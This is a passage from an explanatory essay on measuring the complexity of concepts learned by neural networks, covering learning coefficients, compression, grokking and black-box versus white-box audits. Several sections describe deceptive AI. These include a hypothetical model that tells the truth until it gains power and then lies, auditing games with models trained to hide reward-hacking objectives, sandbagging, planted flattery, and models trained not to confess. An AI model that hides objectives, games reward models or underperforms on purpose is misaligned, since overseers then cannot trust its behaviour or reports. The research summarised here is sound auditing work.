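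The pull towards w* can also distort the result. For language models, Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30 and γ to 300. With these settings and a loss of w², a perfect sampler of the distribution above would give an estimate of 1/12 instead of 1/2, because the pull restricts the weight more than the loss does. With a loss of 1,000w², the estimate would be almost exactly 1/2. So the estimate depends on how steep the loss is, although λ does not. This may partly explain why their estimates for models with millions to billions of parameters are only in the hundreds, which they list as a problem. They therefore compare values only within one model, at different points in its training and with the same settings.

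### One attention head or one kind of text

A single number for a whole network can't tell us about one concept. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, narrowed the measure in two ways. They can hold every weight fixed except those of one component, and measure the volume in the remaining directions. They can also calculate the loss on a different set of data from the one used in training. (The first author is George Wang, who had no part in the "bnik" experiments.)

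They applied this to small language models with only two layers of attention heads between input and output. Some heads in the second layer follow a simple procedure. An *induction head*, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Other heads memorize *multigrams*, which are common sequences of three or four tokens, sometimes with gaps. By the end of training, λ was lower for the heads with simple procedures than for the memorizing heads, and among the memorizing heads, it was higher for those that had memorized more multigrams. When Wang and colleagues grouped the heads only by how their λ had changed during training, the groups matched the types they had identified by studying what the heads do.

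This is good evidence that λ follows something like the length of a procedure. It supports the ranking of the heads but not the numbers themselves, which Wang and colleagues say they can't guarantee are accurate.

Wang and colleagues expected the induction heads to have a higher λ on computer code than on general text, because programs repeat variable names and syntax. They expected heads that memorize phrases rare in code to have a lower λ on code. Both predictions were right. Two induction heads had almost the same λ on general text, but one had a clearly higher λ on code. When the researchers disabled that head, the model's predictions tended to worsen most on punctuation and other syntax.

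A higher λ here means that the loss on code depends more precisely on the head's weights. It doesn't mean that the head's procedure is longer, since the weights are the same on both kinds of text. Wang and colleagues describe the measure, when restricted to one component and one dataset, as the information in that component about the patterns in that data. This is close to the complexity of a concept only if the component serves that concept alone and the data isolate it.

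In their results, one head in the second layer matches brackets but doesn't contain the whole concept. For nested brackets, it came to rely on heads in the first layer, and replacing what it received from them made the predictions worse. For brackets without nesting, the same replacement had little effect by the end of training. So the λ of that head can't be the complexity of bracket matching.

We also can't add up the values for separate parts. In the network whose output is abg, suppose a and b are both 1. If we vary only a or only b, λ is 1/2. If we vary both, λ is still 1/2, not 1, because a change in one weight can make up for a change in the other.

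To make λ differ between green and grue, an examiner could include late stones in the data and label them with the network's own outputs instead of the training labels. In the one-weight network, λ would then be 1/4 if the network had learned green and 1/2 if it had learned grue. But those outputs would already show which concept the network had learned, so the examiner wouldn't need λ to find out.

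### Comparing λ with compression

If λ measures how precisely the weights must keep their values, a network with a high λ should be harder to compress. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of levels and found the smallest number that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Their theory says that the number of bits needed for each weight is roughly

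(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε),

where d is the number of parameters and ε is the permitted increase in loss.

The experiments covered nine model sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at many checkpoints in training. Within each model, checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more levels. Over selected ranges of training, the relationship was nearly linear, with an R² of at least 0.98.

The fit is weaker evidence than it sounds. Urdshals and colleagues excluded some points from the fitted lines, as well as the last part of training, which appeared unstable. More importantly, the estimated λ and the number of levels both rise during training. Plotting the number of levels against the training step gives similar curves, so almost any quantity that rose steadily would have fitted well. Comparing models at the same stage of training but with different values of λ would be a stronger test.

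The line also doesn't directly confirm the formula, which predicts a relationship between λ and bits. Urdshals and colleagues describe the line as relating λ to bits in one place and to the number of levels in another, and both relationships could look straight over a narrow range. The formula also holds only for small tolerances. When ε is 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1. Since λ can't be more than half the number of parameters, the main term can't exceed half a bit per weight.

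Other ways of compressing the models gave mixed support. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with simpler approximations, the models could mostly be compressed less at a higher λ, but this trend levelled off late in the training of the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight did more damage at a higher λ, as expected, while adding noise of a fixed size gave no clear pattern. The results of removing attention heads were too irregular to compare with λ.

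Compression results like these apply to everything the model has learned. If a Pythia model needs more levels later in training, it may hold more concepts, more complex ones, or more memorized text.

### The rise and fall of complexity during grokking

A network trained on a single task is easier to interpret. In *grokking*, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get new ones right. DeMoss and colleagues studied this in small transformers that learn arithmetic modulo 113, in which only the remainder after division by 113 counts. Each operation has 12,769 pairs of numbers. The networks trained on 20% of the pairs for addition and multiplication, and 30% for subtraction and division.

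The general rule is simpler than a list of answers. Listing the 2,554 training answers for addition takes about 17,400 bits, at 6.8 bits per answer, whereas the rule "add and take the remainder" is one short line of code and covers all 12,769 pairs.

DeMoss and colleagues measured a network's complexity by looking for the smallest file that could store its weights. The size of that file is an upper bound on the weights' Kolmogorov complexity. But trained weights contain a lot of noise from the random starting values and the random order of training, and noise doesn't compress. If the weights are compressed without removing the noise first, the file therefore stays almost the same size throughout training.

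The compression program removes noise in the weights, much as a JPEG file leaves out details that people can't see. It replaces each weight matrix with a simpler approximation where that saves space, rounds the numbers, and checks that the training loss has changed by less than a fixed amount. It tries many combinations of approximation and rounding, compresses the acceptable ones with the standard program bzip2, and keeps the smallest file. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than with plain compression.

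In networks trained with *regularization*, which favors simple weights, the file grew while the network memorized its examples and shrank when the network began to generalize. This rise and fall appeared for all four operations and several choices of permitted loss. Without regularization, the file grew and stayed large, and the network never generalized.

The fall is partly a result of the experiment's design, because the regularization in the main experiment penalizes matrices that don't have a simple approximation, and the compression program uses such approximations to save space. When DeMoss and colleagues used rounding alone, they still saw the rise and fall in the networks with this penalty. But the method couldn't detect it for addition and subtraction in networks with only weight decay, a common form of regularization that shrinks all the weights. They attribute this to looser bounds,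 since the files were about twice as large. That is plausible, but it means the shape of the curve can depend on how good the compression is.

The files are also too large to guarantee that the networks will generalize. DeMoss and colleagues use a theorem that limits the error on new cases to the training error plus roughly

√(K / 2n),

where K is the complexity in bits and n is the number of training examples. For addition, this says something useful only if K is below about 5,100 bits, or some 640 bytes. None of their networks came close enough to give a useful limit. The fall in file size therefore accompanies generalization without proving that it must occur.

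The later *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also reports that several proxy measures of complexity decrease together when networks generalize on modular arithmetic. Its explanation of why this happens in transformers is a hypothesis that fits the observations, not a proof about how training works.

Complexity falls in these experiments because the arithmetic network has one short rule to learn, and once it has learned the rule, the memorized answers are no longer needed. Complexity rises in the Pythia models because a language model always has more patterns to learn. The size of the arithmetic network's file reflects the complexity of one concept because the network has only one task. If we trained it on addition and an unrelated task together, the file size would reflect both.

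### Splitting the weights into parts

To measure several concepts in one network, we would have to divide the weights among them. Engineers chose the division into attention heads, but the bracket example shows that a mechanism can span more than one head. *Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to find a division in the trained weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) trains a set of *components*, each with one number for every parameter in the network, so a component can include weights from any layer.

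The method defines a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest description of its behaviour, averaged over the training examples. For each example, the description has to cover only the components the network uses. If the whole network were one component, every example would need all of it, and if each weight were its own component, every example would need a long list. The best division should lie somewhere in between, as it did for dictionaries of features.

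The network that computes grue with one hidden neuron for "green and early" and another for "blue and late" can be split into two components that sum to the original network. One component holds the weights into and out of the first neuron, with zeros everywhere else, and the other holds the rest. A green early stone needs only the first component, and a blue late stone needs only the second. No stone needs both, so this division gives a shorter description than treating the network as one piece.

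In practice, the method can't minimize the description length exactly. It estimates which components the model uses on an example from how much each one contributes to the output, and it minimizes an approximation that is easier to calculate. An error in either step could split one mechanism in two or merge two separate ones.

If the division is right, the size of a component measures a single mechanism, unlike λ for the whole network or the size of a compressed file. It may not measure a single concept, though, since grue in the example needs both components. As with a pruned circuit, the result also depends on the examples. If all the examples are early stones, the shortest description leaves out the second component, and what remains computes "green and early", which matches green only on early stones.

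## What an audit can establish about a concept's complexity

An *audit* is a structured evaluation of a model, often by people who did not build it. Measuring the complexity of a solution in the model's weights requires access to those weights, which a company may not want to give to an outsider. At minimum, an auditor has a list of test cases with the model's output for each. Such a list can establish a lower bound on the complexity of the model's rule, but an upper bound is much harder to establish.

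### A lower bound that only rises

Choose a basis and a set of operators, so that every rule has a length, and let E be the tested cases together with the model's outputs. Let ℓ(E) be the length of the shortest rule that fits all of E. The model's own rule fits E, since it produced the outputs, so the shortest fitting rule can't be longer than that:

ℓ(E) ≤ length of the model's rule.

Suppose further tests extend E to a larger set E′. Any rule that fits E′ also fits E, so ℓ(E) ≤ ℓ(E′). More testing can therefore raise the lower bound but never reduce it.

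For example, suppose a model has learned grue, and an auditor counts literals in the basis {g, t}.

| Tested so far | Shortest rule that fits | Literals |
|---|---|---|
| green early (output 1), blue early (output 0) | g | 1 |
| the same, and green late (output 0) | g AND NOT t | 2 |
| the same, and blue late (output 1) | (g AND NOT t) OR (NOT g AND t) | 4 |

After three tests, the shortest rule that fits is "green and early", which is neither green nor grue and makes the wrong prediction for the blue late stone. The bound of 2 is still correct, because it is only a lower limit on the number of literals in the model's rule. If the model had learned green, the bound would have stayed at 1. It would also have stayed at 1 for the grue model if the auditor had used the basis {r, t}, so a bound means little unless the auditor states the basis.

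An auditor can't show that a rule is very long with only a few tests. If a new case contradicts the shortest rule that fits the earlier cases, we can add an exception for that one input, which takes at most n literals when there are n input bits. Each test therefore raises the minimum length the auditor can establish by at most n literals. With 32 input bits, an auditor needs at least 32 tests to show that a rule has at least 1,000 literals.

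The argument assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input. But language models often sample their words partly at random, so one unlucky answer could permanently push the bound above the true length. The auditor can avoid this by defining the rule as the model's most probable answer and repeating each test enough times to be fairly sure what that answer is.

For formulas, a computer can find ℓ(E) by exhaustive search. The search always ends, because a formula that lists the positive cases will fit. To claim a lower bound of five literals, the auditor has to rule out every formula with four or fewer. A fitting formula found by a shortcut may be longer than necessary, so its length is not a lower bound. The full search soon becomes impractical. With 32 bits there are 64 possible literals, plain or negated, and about 10¹⁸ ways to fill ten positions, although many of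 the resulting formulas are equivalent.

The same inequality holds for Kolmogorov complexity, where the rules are programs, but nobody can compute the bound, or Kolmogorov complexity itself, in general. An auditor could still find a short program that reproduces the test results. Its length is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the complexity of the model's rule, because a shorter program might also reproduce the results and the model's rule might require a longer one.

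### Why Goodman's number is not the upper bound

Nelson Goodman's complexity-value moves in the opposite direction from the lower bound. It falls or stays the same when an auditor learns a fact that puts a predicate in a narrower kind. That alone does not make it an upper bound, so the two numbers may not converge on the concept's complexity.

A network that compares two stones shows that they don't. It receives each stone's colour bit and outputs 1 when the colours match. The table's second column gives the shortest rule that fits, and the third gives Goodman's value for the narrowest kind that the tests have established, counting places and joints as before.

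| Pairs tested so far | Literals | Complexity-value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4 |
| green with green, blue with blue (both 1) | 0 | 3 |
| the same, and green with blue (0) | 2 | 3 |
| the same, and blue with green (0) | 4 | less than 3 |

The first two rows need no literals because the rule "always 1" fits. The value falls to 3 when the auditor knows that every stone matches itself, and falls again when the last test shows that the order of the stones doesn't matter.

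Goodman's value and the number of literals measure different things. Learning that the comparison is symmetric lowers Goodman's value, although the rule still needs four literals. The two numbers cross, so they cannot be lower and upper bounds on the same quantity.

### What an upper bound requires

To put an upper bound on the length of a model's rule, an auditor must write an explicit rule and show that the model's output matches it on every input. For the emeralds, this check takes four tests. The formula for grue then gives an upper bound of 4, which equals the lower bound, so the rule's length is exactly 4.

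With n binary inputs there are 2ⁿ cases. At a thousand tests a second, testing every case would take about 50 days for 32 inputs and almost 600 million years for 64.

Choosing the tests cleverly doesn't help in the worst case. Suppose a model with n input bits sorts by colour except on one input, and the auditor doesn't know which. Testing any other input gives the same result as it would for a model with no exception, so finding the exception may take nearly 2ⁿ tests. Yet with 32 input bits, that exception increases the length from one literal for "green" to 32 for "green, except on this input", because the output now depends on every bit.

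The search is easier when somebody can supply counterexamples. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* mentions Dana Angluin's work on learning finite automata (simple machines with a fixed number of states) from queries and counterexamples. The learner proposes a rule, and a teacher who knows the right answer points out a case where it fails, but an auditor with an opaque model has no such teacher.

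### What random tests leave open

Most audits settle for testing a sample. Suppose the auditor proposes a rule, draws N cases independently from some distribution, and finds that the model follows the rule in all of them. If the model breaks the rule in a share p of the cases in that distribution, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ᴺ.

If a concept's exception rate is p, the chance of finding no exceptions in N independently sampled cases is (1 − p)^N. This chance equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/N, so finding no exceptions in 3,000 cases puts the exception rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, an audit of that size would find no exceptions less than one time in twenty.

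A limit of 0.1% may be good enough for deciding whether to use the model, although it still allows about a thousand exceptions in a million uses. It is almost useless as evidence about the rule's length. Suppose the model has 32 input bits, the proposed rule is "green", and the auditor gave every input an equal chance of selection. Then 0.1% of the inputs is about 4.3 million, and listing each one as an exception could take 32 literals. The auditor knows that the model's actual rule has at least one literal and can say, with 95% confidence, that it has no more than about 137 million.

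The limit also applies only to the distribution that the auditor sampled. If all 3,000 stones in the sample are early, a model that has learned grue passes every test. Even if one stone in 10,000 in the distribution is late, there is a 74% chance that the sample contains none. Testing a single green late stone would show whether the model has learned grue, but the auditor has to suspect that the date matters to choose one deliberately.

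### Arvan's argument from grue

The philosopher Marcus Arvan thinks no amount of evidence can fix this. In his Scientific American opinion article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), he compares two functions a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Both fit everything anyone could have observed before that date, just as green and grue both fit the early emeralds. The date has passed, but the argument works equally well with any later one.

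Arvan concludes that researchers can never know whether a model has learned a misaligned version of its goals until it misbehaves. He thinks safety testing can at best create the illusion of having solved the problem. His argument seems to need five premises, not all of which he states:

1. Whatever researchers observe covers only a tiny part of the situations that a model could face.
2. Infinitely many functions fit those observations, and many of them go wrong later.
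3. Only fit with the observations can favour one function over another.
4. To rely on a model, people have to know which function it has learned.
5. Studying the inside of a model only adds more observations of the same limited kind.

The first two are true of tests on language models, and the calculations above support them. Using a date as the trigger weakens the example, though, because a model gets the date only from its inputs, and a tester in 2025 could have given it a prompt dated 2026. Gaining power is a better trigger because it is much harder to fake. Arvan points out that no safety test has given a language model real control of critical infrastructure, and that researchers can only simulate it and hope the results carry over.

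### Priors over functions

One reply is that a theory's simplicity counts as well as its fit with the observations. *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a question on the web forum LessWrong, notes that our evidence for gravity also fits infinitely many theories in which gravity stops at some future date. We don't worry about these theories because we give simpler ones a higher prior probability. The questioner accepts this reasoning for nature but not for language models, because training can have complex effects that nobody intended.

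Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks favour simple functions. The small networks with random weights that Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied strongly favoured them, but other designs did not.

Arvan also argues that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because for every aligned function that fits the data there are infinitely many misaligned ones. Counting works for lottery tickets because each ticket is equally likely to win. If functions were also equally likely, we could learn nothing from tests about any untested case, whether for a language model or a pocket calculator.

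Whether a preference for short rules defeats the counting argument depends on how steeply the prior probability falls as rules get longer. In the earlier model with 32 input bits, each rule of the form "green, except on one particular input" has 31 more literals than green. If every extra literal halves the prior probability, each of these rules is about two billion times less probable than green, but there are about four billion of them, so together they are twice as probable as green. If every extra literal instead divides the probability by 64, because 64 different literals could fill the position, together they are less than 1/10⁴⁶ as probable as green. For large language models, nobody seems to have measured how steeply the prior falls well enough to settle the question.

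A prior also can't become a proof. Emeralds examined before grue's cutoff date never change the odds between green and grue, so even after a million such tests, choosing between them still relies on the prior, which depends on the choice of basis.

### Approximate guarantees

One could also argue that we don't need to know the exact function. People rely on medicines and aircraft without ruling out every possible exception, and 3,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit on how often a model fails in similar conditions.

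This is a good answer for mistakes that occur at a steady rate. Arvan's example, however, is a model that behaves well in every tested condition and badly in an untested one, and the exception-rate calculation cannot address that case. An approximate guarantee helps only to the extent that the test conditions resemble the conditions of use, and Arvan disputes that they do.

### Access to the weights

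The most direct reply is that looking inside a model does more than add observations of the same kind, because the model's weights and code determine its output on every input, including inputs that nobody will ever try. If a single neuron computes the output and its weight on t is zero, then reading that one number is enough to show that t does not affect the output for any late stone.

A comment on *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* describes how Intel recalled its Pentium processors in 1994 because of a faulty division circuit, at a cost of $475 million. Testing a division circuit on every pair of numbers would take longer than a lifetime. Intel turned to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design does what its specification requires, and according to the comment it has not had another major recall over this sort of design error. Someone who argued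 that finite tests can never be enough would have predicted that reliable division was impossible.

Carrying this over to language models raises two problems. Nobody has written an exact specification for telling the truth, as exists for division. And the short proofs researchers can produce about networks are still weak, as Gross and colleagues found even with tiny transformers.

Arvan rejects the claim that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, "mapped the mind" of a model by isolating millions of concepts. He has a point about the labels, because researchers usually name a dictionary feature after looking at a finite set of texts that activate it, and both "green" and "grue" could fit all of those texts equally well. The weights that compute the feature aren't ambiguous in this way, but someone still has to work out what they do on every input. An audit of the current weights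 also can't show what the model might learn from further training.

Arvan shows that tests alone can't identify a function with certainty, but leaves open whether other evidence could. For large models, this distinction matters less in practice than it may seem, because nobody can yet get that certainty from their weights.

### What each kind of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The last column of the table applies them to the emeralds.

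| Access | What the auditor gets | Use in the emerald case |
|---|---|---|
| black-box | outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | test a late stone |
| grey-box | some internal information, such as activations or output probabilities | see whether t changes anything inside, even where the output stays the same |
| white-box | weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further | show that t can't affect the output on any stone |
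| outside-the-box | training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | discover that training included no late stones |

Outside-the-box access may be the easiest way to improve a black-box audit. It lets the auditor see where the training data left the rule undetermined, and therefore which tests are worth running, although it doesn't reveal the rule itself.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box audits are insufficient. There are too many possible inputs to understand a system from its outputs alone, so auditors must guess which inputs matter, which biases the results. Black-box tests have been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Auditors also can't tell whether an answer came from the model or from a separate filter on its inputs or outputs. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs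 on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

If a company patched a grue model to call one well-known late green test stone green, the model's rule would become grue with an exception, which is longer than grue alone. An auditor who tested only that stone would still report a lower bound of one literal. The bound would be correct, but anyone who took it for the rule's actual length would be badly misled.

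*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the minimum for any informative audit because they give concrete evidence about the particular system, are easy to repeat, and faithfully reflect how the system would behave in practice. This is compatible with the case for more access. Auditors can interpret a test result without a theory of what a neuron represents, so it is a good check on claims based on a model's internals, and one reliable counterexample is enough to refute a proposed rule.

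### Games with planted behaviours

Researchers have tested auditing by training a model to have a flaw (a hidden objective or behaviour) and asking others to find it. They did not ask anyone to measure the flaw's complexity.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model they had trained to exploit errors in reward models, which automatically score a language model's answers, and to hide this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to show which tools helped the teams succeed. In another 2025 game, run by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

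Human teams can't repeat an audit, because they know the answer after the first round. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, in versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, and trained the resulting 56 models not to disclose them. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any was right.

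The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied text openings, which the audited model continued without the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the best black-box tools. The activation tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly on those trained most strongly against confessing.

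One of the planted behaviours has the same form as "green and late". The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, since it had no reason to claim to work there, and none of the white-box tools helped. Making the model write the user's messages worked, because it produced users who said they were from Anthropic, so the agent knew which condition to vary. The agent found the behaviour with this tool in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

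More access did not always bring more success, but this is weak evidence against white-box methods in general. In some cases the tools found relevant features, but the agent failed to form the right hypothesis from them. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may do better.

An audit can also succeed because the model's outputs reveal its flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often its models mentioned their planted bias and how often a black-box audit succeeded.

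In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this, and their experiment comes closest to recovering a rule of known complexity. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model followed a randomly chosen decision tree that used one to four of the fields. Some models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An auditing agent saw the model's decisions on ten random cases, stated a rule, and used it to predict the decisions on other cases.

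When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. For models without explanations, the results depended heavily on the rule's complexity. RelP, the best white-box tool, traces each decision back through the network to score how much each field contributed. The F1 score in the last two columns measures how well the agent identified the fields the rule uses, with 100% for a perfect match.

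| Fields in the rule | Accuracy, ten cases only | Accuracy, with RelP | Field F1, ten cases only | Field F1, with RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

Ten cases are too few for the longer rules. A tree that tests four fields has 16 end points, each with its own answer, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them. Even a program built for decision-tree rules, which answered by a vote among trees that fit the ten cases, got only 58.2% right on four-field rules. This suggests that the difficulty comes mostly from the small number of cases, not from the agent's reasoning.

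RelP helped the agent find the right fields much more than it improved the agent's predictions, because those also required the exact thresholds. Sparse autoencoders and two other white-box methods gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the scores from most of these methods reflected which field was present, regardless of its role in the decision, while RelP's scores mostly reflected whether the rule used the field.

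They also prove a limit on what any such tool can add. If I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output gives about the model's decision beyond the test cases and any explanation, then

gain in best achievable accuracy ≤ √(I / 2).

A tool that adds 0.02 nats can improve accuracy by at most ten percentage points. On this account, access to the weights is useful only for the information the auditor extracts from them.

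Even with planted trees, nobody knows the complexity of the rules the models learned. Zhong and colleagues kept a model if it followed its planted tree in more than 95% of validation cases, and they tested the agents only on inputs where the model's decision agreed with the tree. These restrictions are sensible for comparing tools, but a model that departs from its tree in up to 5% of cases computes a different rule, which could be far longer than the tree.

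Planted behaviours may also differ from those that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers usually implant behaviours by training on a narrow set of examples, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with the resulting models would help with natural ones. The difference matters even more when measuring complexity, because a natural behaviour has no planted rule to check the auditor's answer against.

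## Whether the internal structure fixes a single answer

An auditor can miss an exception by only testing a model, or run out of time reading its weights. With every weight and unlimited time, an examiner could find the rule for binary inputs and its length in any chosen basis. It is less clear whether the weights also determine how complex the learned concept is, and there are three possible positions on this.

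On the *absolute view*, the network carries out one particular computation, and that computation has one true complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend something close to the first claim. They argue that a network contains its own explanation, the *ur-explanation*, which is an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They define explanatory faithfulness as closeness to this account. But people who agreed on the ur-explanation could still measure its length differently.

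On the *relative view*, a mechanism has a complexity only once someone chooses a language for describing it and a way to divide the network into parts. On the *rule-only view*, the mechanism is irrelevant, so two networks with the same outputs have learned equally complex concepts. This view still needs a basis for measuring the rule's length.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three levels of description from the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, which algorithm and representations it uses, and how it physically implements them. For a neural network, we already know essentially everything about the third level. The dispute is whether those facts determine a single algorithm, and whether the algorithm matters.

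### Two networks with the same outputs

Networks A and B each have two outputs, one for green and one for grue, and four inputs, one for each type of emerald, so exactly one input is 1 for any stone. Network A stores the colour bit g and the time bit t in two hidden neurons. It copies g to the green output and computes g XOR t for the grue output. Network B stores the grue bit r and the time bit t. It copies r to the grue output and computes r XOR t, which equals g, for the green output. In both networks, the XOR uses one extra neuron that is active only when both stored bits are 1. Each stored bit is the sum of two inputs, so r is no harder to compute from the inputs than g.

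The two networks give the same outputs for all four types of stone, but an examiner can tell them apart by changing what they store. Flipping the neuron for t changes only the grue output in network A and only the green output in network B. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general case, in which two representations have the same observable outputs but differ under intervention.

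Some measures of complexity also tell the networks apart. The table assumes that the four types of stone are equally common.

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| literals in {g, t}: green, grue | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Goodman's value for the two stored predicates | 2 | 2 |
| Shannon information in the stored bits: green, grue | 1 bit, 1 bit | 1 bit, 1 bit |
| linear probe on the stored bits: green, grue | 1 bit, 0 bits | 0 bits, 1 bit |
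| nodes in the circuit: green, grue | 4, 7 | 7, 4 |
| local learning coefficient of the whole network | the same as B | the same as A |

Measures of the rule cannot distinguish the networks, because their rules are identical. The local learning coefficient cannot distinguish them either, because swapping the two late inputs and the two outputs turns one network into the other. Only the linear probe and the circuit size give different results, and both measure one concept inside one network. By those measures, green is simpler than grue in network A, and the order is reversed in network B.

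Someone who holds the rule-only view can accept all this and ask why it matters. The stones get the same labels either way.

### Orderly and fractured networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that internal structure does matter, using networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Running it at every position produces the picture, which shows the network's behaviour over its whole range of inputs. Each hidden neuron's activations also form a picture, so one can see how the network builds the final one.

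The first networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose favourites from 15 pictures, and the program randomly changed the networks that had generated those favourites, sometimes adding neurons or connections. Visitors had no set target and could follow whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network to copy the skull. Training on the evolved network's irregular wiring got stuck in all three attempts, so they rearranged the wiring into regular layers without changing what the network computes. They gave the layered version new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps on all the pixels of a 256 × 256 image. The skull it produced looks the same as the evolved network's.

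The networks look very different inside. The evolved one has only 24 distinct activation patterns. Left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network has many more patterns, and its activations seem never to be symmetric before the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*, because the network handles one regularity, the symmetry of the face, in separate pieces, and features that should be independent affect each other.

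Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that meant nothing to a viewer, and almost always broke the symmetry. Networks for a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. One weight in the evolved apple network only swung the stem. They printed the examples that showed both kinds of network at their best, but also published all the others.

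Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network would look just as orderly if its layers were described along different axes. They redrew the activations along their directions of greatest variation, and changed the weights in random directions instead of one at a time. The trained network still looked disorderly, while the evolved skull still changed in meaningful ways. Training networks with only ReLU neurons, a standard type that outputs its summed input if positive and 0 otherwise, did not remove the disorder either.

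The comparison has some weaknesses. The two networks match closely at 65,536 pixels, but both can draw the picture at any resolution, and training doesn't force them to agree between those pixels. "Meaningful" is also a human judgement, and people selected the evolved networks over many generations by looking at pictures, which could favour networks whose weights control things people notice. Gradient descent may not be the cause of the disorder, either. In an earlier experiment that Kumar and colleagues cite, the Picbreeder algorithm had to reproduce a given picture without human guidance, and it produced networks with more neurons and connections than the originals.

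For large models, the evidence is only suggestive. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but failed all three times with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. We would expect this if it had separate procedures for adding different things. GPT-4 got such questions right, but Kumar and colleagues point out that this could mean either that one procedure had replaced several or that the separate procedures now covered more cases. We can't tell which from the outputs alone, and nobody can display everything a language model does as a picture.

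What we can conclude about complexity from the skulls depends on why we are measuring it. The rule-only view is enough if we only want to predict the colours of the pixels. But the mechanism matters a great deal if we want to predict the effect of a small change to the weights, and Kumar and colleagues expect it to matter for further training too. A single number for the mechanism might not help, though. They distinguish an orderly representation from a compressed one, because the shortest network that draws the skull might have no separate control for the mouth or for one eye.

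### Thousands of explanations for one XOR

Even if the mechanism matters, the usual tests may not identify it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the rule for grue. The network was small enough for them to count the explanations that pass those tests.

They first searched for circuits by running every possible part of the network alone, with the rest deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the logic gates, such as AND and OR, that its neurons could be computing, given the neurons that feed them. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

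Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a formula for XOR and looking for neurons that match its intermediate steps. They tested each match with an *interchange intervention*, which replaces some activations with those from another input and checks whether the output changes as the formula predicts. They tried two formulas. Both passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

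When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for formulas from 8 to 3,700. These are undercounts, because Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that included most of the network. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

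The experiment assumes that every step in an explanation is a logic gate with a value of 0 or 1. It treats two explanations as conflicting if they name different gates or put the same gates in different places. Some of these conflicts are minor, since adding one idle neuron to a circuit makes it count as a different circuit. The circuit test is also lenient, because a part that can compute XOR alone may not be the part the full network uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for the whole network, including anything the explanation leaves out. So someone who holds the absolute view can reply that the network has one mechanism and the tests are too weak to find it.

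For measuring complexity, a tie between explanations may not matter. Besides the formula used so far, grue has another with four literals:

(g OR t) AND NOT (g AND t)

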